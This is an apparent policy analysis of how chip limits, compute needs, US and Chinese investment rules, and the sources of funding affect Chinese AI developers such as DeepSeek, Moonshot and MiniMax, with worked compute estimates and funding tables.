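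Even without these defences, distillation would do more to help a follower catch up than to help it overtake the leader. A student model can copy only what its teacher can do, and only after the teacher's developer has released it. By then, the leader is usually working on the next model. A distiller can combine several teachers or surpass one of them in a narrow field, but to surpass them more broadly it has to do its own trial and error, which takes chips.

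### Compute after the initial training

Developers now do much of that trial and error through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Each attempt requires running the model, sometimes for hours, so a developer short of chips can run fewer of them. DeepSeek improved V4.1-Flash in post-training by scaling up the data, tasks and attempts, without using new algorithms.

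Models also use compute when they answer. DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash matches V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget, so a developer can build a smaller model but may then need more compute for longer answers. High token use also reduces K3's cost advantage. Dean Ball of OpenAI found the model "very token hungry", and The Decoder cites an average cost of $0.94 per task, only slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04.

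AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, multiply the demand. Every time an agent uses a tool, the model has to read the result, and its record of the task grows. Running a model takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training it, so V4-Pro's users would match the arithmetic of its initial training after:

3 × 33 trillion = 99 trillion tokens

A million people who each exchange 2,000 tokens a day with a chatbot would need more than a century to reach that point. If each instead had an agent that processed a million tokens a day, they would need 99 days. The actual amount of computation would be lower, because the model can reuse its stored record of text it has already processed. But that record takes up memory, and DeepSeek names memory and data transfer, along with computation, as the main obstacles to making its models cheaper to run.

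Efficiency gains do not necessarily reduce the demand for chips. DeepSeek says V4's savings make longer tasks and more thinking practical, and cheaper answers attract more users. Anika Somaia, an employee of Google DeepMind, said that a small laboratory like Moonshot may find ways to train a frontier model with little compute but still be unable to afford to serve it.

### Adoption and low cost

Some Chinese companies and officials care less about having the best model than about putting AI to use. Kyle Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that China was running "several different AI races", in efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about matching human intelligence in general, but Chan thinks policymakers mainly want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. For most of these uses, a cheap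 model that trails the frontier by six months is good enough.

Chan thinks Chinese developers focus on efficiency partly because they lack chips and capital. American companies are pursuing some of the same methods, including 4-bit arithmetic, but need them less. He believes the controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term even though efficiency, smuggling, rented chips and distillation kept the lag short.

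Releasing models openly also gets around part of the chip shortage. Chan reports that Airbnb runs its customer service on Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb can run the model on American computers, so Alibaba needs no extra chips. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Export controls on chips can do little to limit this spread, except by delaying the next Chinese model or making it worse.

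But the strategy brings in less money. Chan notes that American companies earn far more directly from their closed models, while anyone can run an open one without paying its developer. A start-up that gives away its best model still has to pay for the compute to train the next one, and much of that money has to come from investors until the company earns enough from customers.

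## What do the American and Chinese rules on investment forbid?

American venture funds used to be an obvious source of money for Chinese AI start-ups, but Washington and Beijing now both restrict such deals. The Treasury Department administers the American rules. Investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is legal, rather than apply for a licence as chip exporters do under the Commerce Department's rules, and Treasury can punish them later if they are wrong.

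### The American programme in force

President Biden ordered the programme in August 2023, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. The detailed rules are in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024). Treasury reasons that American investors give a start-up more than cash, because a well-known fund also brings prestige, management advice, and introductions to engineers, customers and other investors. This may be why the rules focus on stakes that involve a relationship with the company and mostly exempt shares bought on the stock market.

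The rules apply to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to companies organised under American law, and to anyone in the United States. American companies must also take all reasonable steps to stop the foreign companies they control from making banned investments. An American partner at a Singapore fund may not approve a banned deal for the fund, but the fund can go ahead if that partner stays out of the negotiations and the decision.

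A target company counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters, registration or main place of business in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, or if Chinese owners hold at least half of it. Many Chinese start-ups register a holding company in the Cayman Islands, but they still count as Chinese if their managers run the business from Beijing. The rules cover purchases of shares and convertible notes, joint ventures, and new subsidiaries in China. They exclude ordinary loans unless the lender also gets a share of the profits, a board seat or something similar.

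For AI companies, the outcome depends on what their systems are for and how much compute went into training them:

| What the Chinese company develops | Rule for an American investor |
|---|---|
| A system meant for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Ban |
| A system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Ban |
| A system trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequences such as DNA | Ban |
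| A system designed to allow military or surveillance use, among others, though the company does not intend it for that | Notice |
| A system meant for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | Notice |
| A system trained with more than 10²³ operations | Notice |
| Any other AI system | No restriction |

A notice is a form the investor must file within 30 days after completing the deal, so Treasury may not learn of an investment until the start-up already has the money. A deal that would otherwise need only a notice is illegal if the company is on certain American blacklists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List.

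The programme also bars Americans from investing in Chinese companies that make logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, make the more advanced kinds of memory, use advanced packaging, or design chips that exceed the main export limits. They must notify the US government of investments in other Chinese chip designers and factories.

### How high are the compute thresholds?

The notice threshold is low. OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, three times as many as the threshold. For newer models, a common estimate is six operations per active parameter for each training token. Applied to DeepSeek's V3 and V4-Pro, this gives:

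V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴

Both models are well above the level for a notice, and V4-Pro is only 3% below the level for a ban. The estimate leaves out post-training and some of the arithmetic for long documents, so V4-Pro's true total could easily be above the level for a ban. An American fund considering a stake in DeepSeek would have to find out whether it is. Treasury expects a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", and it may treat an investor who failed to ask as one who had reason to know.

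Reaching the ban threshold is also fairly cheap. At V3's reported cost per operation, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take about $17 million in chip rental, roughly an eighth of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. Even without new rules, the ban would probably soon cover most of China's leading developers.

### Exceptions

Americans may buy any security that trades on a public exchange in any country, and shares in American-registered mutual funds and index funds. They may also invest up to $2 million in a venture fund as a passive partner, or more if the fund promises by contract not to use their money for deals the rules cover. These exceptions do not apply if the investor gets a board seat or other rights beyond a small shareholder's usual protections.

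The exception for listed shares leads to an odd result for Z.ai. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025, which made private American investment in it illegal. A year later Z.ai listed in Hong Kong, and an American can now buy its shares through a broker without telling Treasury. (A separate, older Treasury list does bar Americans from trading shares in some companies with alleged military ties, including SMIC.)

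### About 100 notices and one fine

Investors have filed far fewer notices than the U.S. Department of the Treasury allowed for. In 2024 the department based its cost estimates on a maximum of 318 notices a year, or about 560 over 21 months. According to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), it had received about 100 after 21 months, from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals. Investors may have lost interest in China, used the exceptions or failed to file.

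At least one investor has failed to file a required notice. Amidi LLC, the American parent of the start-up accelerator Plug and Play, owns a Chinese fund that put $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai robotics and AI company, in April 2025. Treasury discovered the deal through its own monitoring and fined Amidi $200,000, the first penalty under the programme. The investment was apparently legal, according to the National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). Treasury did not explain why the deal needed a notice, but Legal 500's *Treasury's First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026) suggests it was because Noematrix develops AI to control robots.

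The maximum fine is $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). Amidi therefore paid about half the maximum for missing a form on a very small deal. Treasury clearly watches small deals, but it has not yet announced a penalty for a banned investment.

### The COINS Act and the October 2026 proposal

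The original programme rested on an executive order, which a later president could have withdrawn. Congress put the programme into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the annual defence bill. The act added supercomputing and hypersonic systems. It also added Russia, Iran and a few other countries, but this may matter little because American sanctions already restrict investment there, as Mondaq's *COINS Act Codifies And Expands Outbound Investment Rules* points out.

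On 22 October 2026, Treasury proposed rules to carry out the act that go much further on AI than the act requires. The rules would bar Americans from making a covered investment in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, or "SI system" in the government's new terminology. They would also remove the compute thresholds, the tests of intended use and the option of filing a notice.

Treasury explains that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models", as quoted in Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). Treasury also finds it harder than before to separate one intended use from another. According to the National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI*, developers now improve their models with synthetic data and new kinds of post-training, so training compute has become a poorer guide to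 what a model can do.

DeepSeek's recent models partly support this. Training V4.1-Flash took at most about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ would have missed it but caught V4-Pro, even though DeepSeek's own tests found the two about equally good before post-training. But this is a better argument for lowering the threshold, or combining it with test results, than for having none. A rough measure is enough to show that a company selling a customer-service chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen is far from the frontier.

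In 2024 Treasury considered covering the whole AI sector but decided against it, because the cost to Americans would have been much higher and the rule would have caught systems with purely commercial uses. The COINS Act still allows technical limits, as an article in the National Law Review (2026) notes, so the total ban is Treasury's own choice. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls such broad prohibitions uncharacteristic of the second Trump administration, which has often taken a relaxed approach to technology controls.

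A supporter of the ban could answer that money helps China's military even when it goes to an ordinary AI company. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, that capital can speed up military capabilities just as technology transfers can. On that view a threshold is irrelevant, since any developer might later work for the military. But the same reasoning would apply to listed companies, and Treasury proposes not to restrict investment in those.

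### Who would count as an AI developer?

The proposed ban would cover many companies that have never trained a model. A company that "enhances or extends the capability" of someone else's model would count as a developer, and so would makers of AI agents, self-driving cars and AI-controlled robots. A holding company could count just for directing an affiliate's AI work. The ban would explicitly exempt only companies that use an off-the-shelf system internally and do not sell the result. Holland & Knight expects the ban to cover most China-based companies with an AI-enabled product.

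Treasury would look at where a company does most of its business as well as where its managers are based. A start-up with a head office in Singapore or California could therefore count as Chinese if its main operations were in China.

The new rules would require a notice only for investments above $50,000, but Holland & Knight point out that the ban has no such minimum. Wiseman and Tang reported that the minimum would apply to both. Every covered AI deal would fall under the ban, so even a $10,000 stake in an AI start-up would be illegal. Amidi's investment in Noematrix, which apparently needed only a form in 2025, would be illegal too.

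The proposal would also tighten the chip rules by banning investment in companies that make high-bandwidth memory above a certain speed for its size. High-bandwidth memory is the component that currently limits Huawei's output.

None of this is in force yet, and the current rules apply until the new ones take effect. Treasury is taking comments until 7 December 2026 and has until 13 March 2027 to issue the final rules. They would not be retroactive, so a fund could keep the shares it already owns, but buying more in the start-up's next funding round would presumably count as a new investment. The details may still change. Treasury proposed two quite different versions of the exception for fund investors before settling on the $2 million one in 2024, and it has now specifically asked for alternatives to the AI ban.

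### One private deal and one public one

Suppose a Californian venture fund wants to pay $20 million for 5% of a private Beijing start-up whose only product is a general-purpose chatbot. Another American investor wants to spend the same amount on MiniMax shares, which trade in Hong Kong. Neither would get a board seat or other special rights.

| Investment | Current rules | October 2026 proposal |
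|---|---|---|
| Private start-up, model trained with up to 10²³ operations | Legal, no notice | Banned |
| Private start-up, more than 10²³ and up to 10²⁵ operations | Legal, notice within 30 days | Banned |
| Private start-up, more than 10²⁵ operations | Banned | Banned |
| MiniMax shares bought on the Hong Kong exchange | Legal, no notice | Legal, no notice |

If the venture fund broke the ban, Treasury could fine it up to $40 million and force it to sell the stake. Under the current rules, deliberate offenders also face up to 20 years in prison. The proposal contains only civil penalties, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

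The amount of compute behind MiniMax's models doesn't affect whether Americans may buy its listed shares. One justification is that someone who buys shares on an exchange usually pays another shareholder, so the company gets no new money or advice. But companies raise money when they first list, and they can raise more by selling new shares later. The proposal would also make listing somewhat easier. According to Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026), American banks could temporarily hold a company's shares while helping to sell them in an initial public offering. A start-up that lost access to American venture funds could therefore still raise money from American investors by going public, if it could survive on other money until then.

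### Beijing's restrictions on American money

In April 2026, Chinese authorities also reportedly told several AI companies, including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, to refuse American investment unless the government approved it. Press reports are the only public source for this instruction, so it is unclear whether, for example, it covers a Singapore fund with some American partners.

The instruction arose from the case of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes an AI agent. In 2025, the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, and the company moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. That December, Meta agreed to buy it, reportedly for $2 billion or more. China's commerce ministry began reviewing the sale in January 2026, and in late April the country's planning agency ordered the companies to cancel it. Beijing evidently still regarded Manus's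 technology as Chinese despite the move to Singapore.

Manus also illustrates what the American proposal would change. Its agent relied heavily on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Under the current American rules, a company generally does not count as developing an AI system if it builds a product on someone else's model without designing or substantially changing it. Under the proposal, developing an agent that extends another company's model would count. An investment like Benchmark's, made while Manus still had much of its business in China, would probably be illegal.

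China has had a formal security review for foreign investment since 2021, but outside the defence sector it applies mainly when a foreign investor gains control of a company. A venture fund that buys 5% of a start-up would not normally need one. The April instruction therefore gave Beijing influence over ordinary fundraising that the published review had not given it.

In June 2026, Beijing added rules on moving capital and technology abroad. These make it riskier for other founders to follow Manus's route of developing a product in China, moving the company to Singapore and then looking for an American buyer.

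Either government can now stop a deal that the other would allow. If Treasury withdrew its proposal, Moonshot would still need Beijing's approval to take money from a Californian fund. If Beijing approved, the fund would still have to comply with Treasury's rules.

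## How much do Chinese AI companies depend on foreign money?

The damage either government's investment rules can do depends partly on how much foreign money Chinese AI companies use. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent use very little, since they pay for chips and researchers mostly out of profits. Foreigners own some of their shares. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms draw US investments* (2025) reported that American-managed funds were increasing their stakes in Alibaba, but such purchases seldom bring the company new money.

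Start-ups do need outside money, and in 2026 the best-known ones raised a lot of it:

| Company | When | How | Amount raised | Resulting valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | January 2026 | Hong Kong listing | $559 million | $6.6 billion |
| MiniMax | January 2026 | Hong Kong listing | $619 million | $6.6 billion |
| Moonshot | January 2026 | Private round | $700 million | $10 billion |
| Moonshot | May 2026 | Private round | $2 billion | $20 billion |
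| Moonshot | July 2026 | Private round | $3.5 billion | $35 billion |
| DeepSeek | June 2026 | Private round | $7.4 billion | Over $50 billion |
| DeepSeek | October 2026 | Private round | About $15.7 billion | $92 billion |

### Where the start-ups get their money

The figures for the two listings come from *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), an analysis for the data company PitchBook. MiniMax's listing raised more than four times what the company had spent on research compute in a year, and Z.ai's raised about two and a half times what Z.ai had spent. Both share prices then rose sharply, and by May MiniMax was worth about $33 billion and Z.ai $56 billion, according to iAfrica's *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation*. At that valuation, MiniMax could have raised $1.65 billion by selling new shares worth 5% of its value.

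Nobody seems to know how much of the money in these share sales is foreign. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley worked on MiniMax's listing, and by late September Wall Street banks had helped run 19 Chinese high-tech share sales worth $17.2 billion in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Ahead of Trump, Xi meeting, investors play both sides of AI divide*. That was nearly 30% of the money the sector raised through share sales. These banks sell to investors from many countries and usually share the work with Chinese banks, so the $17.2 billion isn't a measure of how much Americans invested.

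Moonshot has raised its money privately so far. In late 2025, the venture firm IDG Capital led a $500 million round that also included Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development*. Moonshot then had more than $1.4 billion in cash and planned to spend part of it on computing capacity for K3. The venture arm of Meituan, a food-delivery company, led a round in May that included the state-owned phone company China Mobile. In July, Moonshot raised $3.5 billion after seeking $1 billion to $2 billion, according to The Straits Times' *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (the headline is in Singapore dollars).

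Moonshot has since closed another private round at a valuation of about $50 billion. It plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027 and may raise up to $5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. To prepare, it is reportedly unwinding its offshore holding structure, the kind foreign funds have usually used to invest in Chinese start-ups.

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised $7.4 billion on unusual terms. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about $3 billion of that himself. The other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, for at least five years and without voting rights, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. The only exception was China's National AI Industry Investment Fund, which invested directly, kept its voting rights and can sell when it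 likes. It contributed about $150 million, or 2% of the total, according to Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*.

DeepSeek reportedly sought 50 billion yuan in its October round and raised about 105.5 billion. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) identified the investors from company registration records. Tencent and funds backed by CATL, a battery maker, each supplied about 9.6%, or $1.5 billion. China Mobile and an entity under the brokerage Citic Securities each supplied 7.7%. Nearly all the investors are Chinese. IDG Capital, also on the list, is harder to classify because it came to China as one of the foreign firms that financed the country's first internet companies.

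### How large is the gap with the United States?

According to Tng and George, venture investment in Chinese AI companies fell from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $7.8 billion in 2023. It rose to $11.0 billion in 2024, was $10.5 billion in 2025, and had already reached $9.1 billion in the first three and a half months of 2026.

The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* gives a somewhat higher figure for 2025. Chinese AI companies received $13.9 billion that year and American ones $194 billion, about 14 times as much. In the same data, Chinese venture investors put $17.2 billion into AI companies around the world, more than Chinese AI companies received from all investors. This suggests that China was not short of venture money overall, although the OECD could not identify the investors' countries for $36 billion of deals.

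Venture figures leave out what companies spend on AI from their own profits, so they miss most of Alibaba's and ByteDance's investment in AI. They can also be wrong about individual companies. PitchBook's data include a $700 million round for DeepSeek in August 2025, ten months before what every news report describes as DeepSeek's first outside funding. If that round never happened, the 2025 total is about 7% too high.

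Estimates for 2026 are further apart. The Chinese data company ITjuzi counted more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) of AI funding in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). PitchBook's count ended in April, and the two would match only if Chinese AI companies had raised almost $36 billion in the following eleven weeks. DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised $9.4 billion in that time. ITjuzi probably counts more kinds of companies and deals.

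Either way, investment boomed in 2026. An executive at Fosun Capital, a Chinese venture investor, said that start-ups now quote investors different prices for signing within three days, seven days or a month. DeepSeek's two rounds came to about $23 billion, more than twice PitchBook's total for all of Chinese AI in 2025 but less than a fifth of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026 alone.

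Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, considers a lack of money a bigger threat to China's next generation of AI companies than technology. In the first quarter of 2026, venture investment of all kinds was $20 billion in China and $267 billion in the United States. Yap runs the Asian business of a financing company and wrote before DeepSeek's October round became public, but the gap is real. It doesn't show that Chinese companies depend on foreign money, since a company can raise much less than its rivals and still get nearly all of it at home.

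### Why the figures for foreign money disagree

Most statistics on foreign investment count the full value of any deal in which a foreigner took part. Suppose a start-up raises $100 million, with $10 million from an American fund and the rest from nine Chinese investors. Wang's and PitchBook's figures would treat all $100 million as involving foreigners. The OECD divides each deal equally among the investors' countries, so it would credit the United States with $50 million, five times what the American fund supplied.

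Two estimates of American investment in Chinese start-ups of all kinds show how much this matters. Navas and Gao (2023), in *Examining US Investments in China*, counted the full value of venture deals with an American investor. Rhodium Group's *Big Strides in a Small Yard* estimated how much the Americans themselves put in:

| Year | Full value of deals with US investors | US money | US money as a share |
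|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $48.5 billion | $14.4 billion | 30% |
| 2022 | $14.5 billion | $1.27 billion | 9% |

The two firms define American investors differently, so the last column is rough. A single deal also has a large effect on the first column. Ant Group, the payments company linked to Alibaba, raised $14 billion in 2018 with some American participation, and that round makes up 29% of the year's total.

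The estimates of foreign investors' share also measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | Full value of all venture deals with a foreign investor | 54.8% in 2018, about 20% in 2023 |
| Shanghai DZH | Start-up funding from abroad | About 50% in 2018, just over 10% in early 2025 |
| CSET | Full value of AI deals with an American investor | 37% for 2015–2021 |
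| Tng and George | Full value of AI venture deals with a foreign investor | 9–10% at its peak, 3.7% in 2023, 7.1% in 2025, 21.6% in early 2026 |

KrASIA, a business news site, reported the figures from Shanghai DZH, a financial data company, which cover January to August for 2025.

The estimates disagree partly because they cover different industries. Wang's figures include the enormous funding rounds that foreigners joined at consumer internet companies such as Ant, while Tng and George count only AI companies. That can't explain why Tng and George's share differs from the one in CSET's 2023 study, which also covers only AI. CSET counts only American investors, so its share should be lower, but it is about four times as high.

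The most likely explanation is that the databases classify different investors as foreign. HongShan, an investor in Moonshot, used to be the Chinese branch of the American firm Sequoia. Several other foreign firms have also split off their Chinese businesses. If a database now lists HongShan as Chinese, its old deals may stop counting as foreign, even though some of the money came from Americans. A split can therefore lower the recorded foreign share even if no foreign investor withdraws money.

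Sorting by currency has the opposite problem. Chinese venture funds raise money in either yuan or dollars, and many people treat the dollar funds as foreign. Navas and Gao explain that some of these dollar funds have hardly any American investors. Their managers chose dollars to make it easier to bring in overseas investors later and to list companies abroad.

Every data series that covers both periods shows that foreign participation fell steeply after 2018, and most of the fall came before the American investment rules. Rhodium Group estimates that American venture money in China had fallen by 91% by 2022, the year before President Biden ordered the rules. Wang blames tension between the two governments, Beijing's crackdown on its own technology companies, and the growing difficulty of listing in New York. According to Navas and Gao, American listings by Chinese start-ups fell from about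 18 a year to three in 2022. The prospect of the rules then drove out some of the remaining investors. Dollar funds raised nearly 14% of new Chinese venture money in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025.

The jump to 21.6% in early 2026 looks like a revival, but it rests on very few deals. Foreigners took part in only 2.9% of the 286 AI deals in that period:

286 × 0.029 ≈ 8 deals

$9.1 billion × 0.216 ≈ $2.0 billion

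If Moonshot's $700 million round in January was one of the eight, it alone accounts for almost 8 of the 21.6 percentage points. The count ended on 12 April, around when Beijing reportedly began telling Moonshot and others not to accept American money without its approval.

For 2025, the same method gives about $750 million of deals with a foreign investor. If foreigners supplied 30% of the money in those deals, as Americans did in 2018, they contributed roughly $220 million, or 2% of all venture investment in Chinese AI. The true figure is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out foreign money inside Chinese-run funds, which can keep investing money they raised before 2022 for years. Even if foreigners contributed several times as much, most of the money going to Chinese AI start-ups would still be Chinese.

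Chinese AI companies depended more on foreign money a few years ago. CSET found that 167 American investors took part in 401 investment deals in these companies from 2015 to 2021, 17% of all such deals. The 401 deals were worth $40.2 billion in total, but CSET could not tell how much of that came from American investors.

### What replaced the dollars

State money filled much of the gap. In 2024, state-owned investors provided 82% of new commitments to Chinese venture funds, according to Wang. Yet government-affiliated investors took part in only about 16% of start-up funding rounds in early 2025, as KrASIA reports. Both figures can be true because the state often invests through privately managed funds, and then only the private fund's name appears in the deal.

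Investors have committed 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) to government guidance funds over two decades. Less than this is available to start-ups, because the total includes money for infrastructure projects and commitments that investors have not paid. Nearly a quarter of the capital these funds invested between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related companies.

Beijing has added two national funds since 2025, on top of the Big Fund for chips. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, which has votes in DeepSeek, has 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) and focuses on young companies throughout the AI supply chain. A second fund of 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) invests in AI, quantum technology, medicine and other priority fields, and Beijing hopes it will attract a trillion yuan from local governments and private investors. DeepSeek's October round alone was larger than either fund, though both funds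 are meant to last many years and cover many industries.

Guidance funds nominally have 15 to 20 years to get their money back, but Wang finds that the investors who finally put the money into companies often want returns within three to five years. The national fund pays into regional funds, which pay into smaller ones, and each adds its own conditions. Local officials want results before their next posting, and many require a company to invest in their area in return. The private managers at the end of the chain have to repay their own investors, and Chinese funds run for less time than Western ones.

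More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a buyback clause. If the company misses a target, such as listing by a certain date, it has to buy back the investor's shares with interest. Suppose that a fund invests $10 million and the contract sets a five-year deadline and 8% interest (an invented rate):

$10 million × 1.08⁵ ≈ $14.7 million

A start-up that misses the deadline is probably short of cash already. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable, and a founder who can't pay may end up on a national blacklist of debtors. Guidance from China's highest court gives investors only six months to use the clause, so a fund that would rather wait may feel it has to act.

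Such terms suit a company with a product to sell next year much better than one that wants to spend several years and hundreds of millions of dollars on a better model. But they seem to depend heavily on bargaining power. An unknown founder with a promising idea has to accept a buyback clause, while DeepSeek got its investors to accept nearly the reverse, a five-year lock-up and no votes.

Early-stage investment in Chinese AI fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, according to Tng and George. Yap says that state-backed funds prefer more mature companies, whereas Wang says that state money dominates the early stage. Both could be true if private investment in young companies fell faster than state investment grew. The two national funds are too new to have had much effect on the 2025 figures.

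### What foreign investors bring besides cash

American investors were most active in early-stage funding, which has since become the scarcest kind. CSET found that 91% of their deals with Chinese AI companies were venture investments, mostly in young firms. Emily Weinstein, who co-wrote the study, thought the money mattered less than being able to say that a company like Intel had invested. She said in KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors* that Chinese AI companies would find the money anyway. A famous backer makes other investors, Chinese and foreign, more willing to invest.

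Navas and Gao describe how dollar funds also connected Chinese founders with American talent, technology and business models as the mobile internet grew, and helped them list abroad. These funds were more willing than yuan funds to invest large sums in a company before anyone knew whether it would make money. American investors mostly wanted a financial return, while local governments also wanted factories or jobs.

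Some of this help matters less now. Moonshot and DeepSeek are too well known to need an American fund to vouch for them, and Hong Kong has largely replaced New York as the place to list. Tencent and Alibaba can also offer access to their chips, which a start-up short of compute may value more than introductions in California.

Access to foreign customers is harder to replace. Yap notes that Chinese business software companies sell mainly at home, which limits their revenue, while American rivals already have customers and trusted brands worldwide. An American investor can introduce a Chinese start-up to buyers who would otherwise never consider it. Tencent or a Shanghai city fund will struggle to do the same with American buyers, some of whom may avoid a start-up partly owned by a state fund.

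## Does cutting off foreign money slow AI development?

Limits on foreign investment could slow a Chinese AI company by reducing its cash for chips and engineers, or by cutting it off from the advice and contacts that a foreign investor brings. Paul Rosen, the Treasury official in charge of investment security, mentioned both effects when he announced the final American rule in October 2024, according to Capacity Media's *US Treasury Department restricts US investments in Chinese AI, chips*. The two effects need separate tests, because a Chinese investor may be able to replace an American fund's cash but not its contacts.

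### When does a smaller budget mean fewer chips?

A company can buy chips until either its money or the supply runs out:

chips obtained = the smaller of (budget ÷ price) and (chips available)

Suppose that a start-up has $300 million for chips that cost $30,000 each, and that it then loses 30% of this budget. The effect depends on how many chips it can find:

| Situation | Chips it can afford | Chips available | Chips obtained |
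|---|---|---|---|
| Short supply, full budget | 10,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Short supply, 30% less money | 7,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Free rental, full budget | 10,000 | No limit | 10,000 |
| Free rental, 30% less money | 7,000 | No limit | 7,000 |

If only 6,000 chips are available, the start-up could lose up to 40% of its budget and still afford all of them. If it can rent as many chips as it wants, it loses 30% of its compute.

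The example assumes a fixed price, but sellers usually charge more when chips are scarce, as Huawei and other Chinese designers have done. Suppose that two start-ups with $300 million each compete for 12,000 chips. The price rises to $50,000 and each gets 6,000. If one of them then loses 30% of its money, the price settles at $42,500:

$210 million ÷ $42,500 ≈ 4,900 chips

$300 million ÷ $42,500 ≈ 7,100 chips

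The poorer start-up loses about 1,100 chips to its rival. An investment limit can therefore hurt one developer without reducing China's total compute.

Tighter chip rules can make investment rules matter less. Before November 2026, a company that rented all its compute, as MiniMax did, could rent chips fairly freely, so losing money would have left it with fewer chips. The new limits on rentals push such companies towards a situation where chips are scarce and extra money buys few more of them. If BIS grants licences generously, money will matter more again.

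Start-ups that lose money are an exception, because they need investors to stay in business as well as to buy chips. For example, a start-up with $120 million in the bank that loses $10 million a month can survive for 12 months. With 30% less cash, it can survive for only 8.4 months, and if its next model takes ten months to finish, it may never release that model. A chip shortage makes this worse by delaying the products that would bring in revenue, so export controls and investment restrictions reinforce each other for such a company. If the start-up failed, China would lose less than the start-up's investors, because rivals could hire its engineers and take over its chips.

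### A chip rule that stopped a loan

The model treats money and chip supply as separate, but a chip rule can also cut off funding. For example, *Jensen Huang is back* in The Straits Times reported that a $480 million loan for ByteDance's Malaysian data centre had been paused. At an assumed $30,000 to $50,000 a chip, the loan would buy roughly 10,000 to 16,000 Nvidia chips, far more than the site could rent to ByteDance without a licence under the November rule. The lenders were presumably counting on ByteDance's rent for repayment, and that rent now depends on a decision by BIS.

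The investment rules don't explain the pause in the loan, because they generally don't cover ordinary loans. The October 2026 proposal includes an exception for bank lending, according to the National Law Review. ByteDance was not short of money either. The bankers have only paused the loan, and a licence could revive it. If financing for Chinese AI falls in 2027, some of the fall may be due to the chip rule rather than the investment rules.

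### Do Chinese investors fill the gap?

The most careful evidence comes from the trade war of 2018 and 2019. *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022) studied 5,518 Chinese venture funds that had invested in manufacturing. It measured each industry's exposure by dividing the new American tariffs on its exports by the value of its worldwide exports. It then split the industries into a more exposed half, including computers and electrical equipment, and a less exposed half, including food and textiles.

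Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how investment changed in the two halves after the tariffs began. They applied it separately to private funds and to government funds, which they defined as funds with at least 20% state money.

Private funds' chance of investing in the exposed industries in a given quarter fell by a little over two percentage points relative to the other industries, which is large compared with the average chance of 2.6%. For government funds, the fall was between 0.3 and 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from no change. The prospects of a stock-market listing had worsened about equally for companies backed by either kind of fund, so government funds apparently kept investing for reasons other than profit.

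The method may exaggerate how much private investors pulled back. If a fund moved its money from electronics to food, investment would fall in the exposed half and rise in the other, so the comparison would count the same move twice.

Chen and colleagues found that the state did not replace private money everywhere. Government funds made fewer first investments in exposed start-ups and concentrated on later rounds, especially for companies with many patents. Doubling a start-up's patent applications raised its chance of getting later state funding by 3.6 percentage points, about a third of the average. Established developers could probably count on such support, but founders without a track record would have had a harder time getting it.

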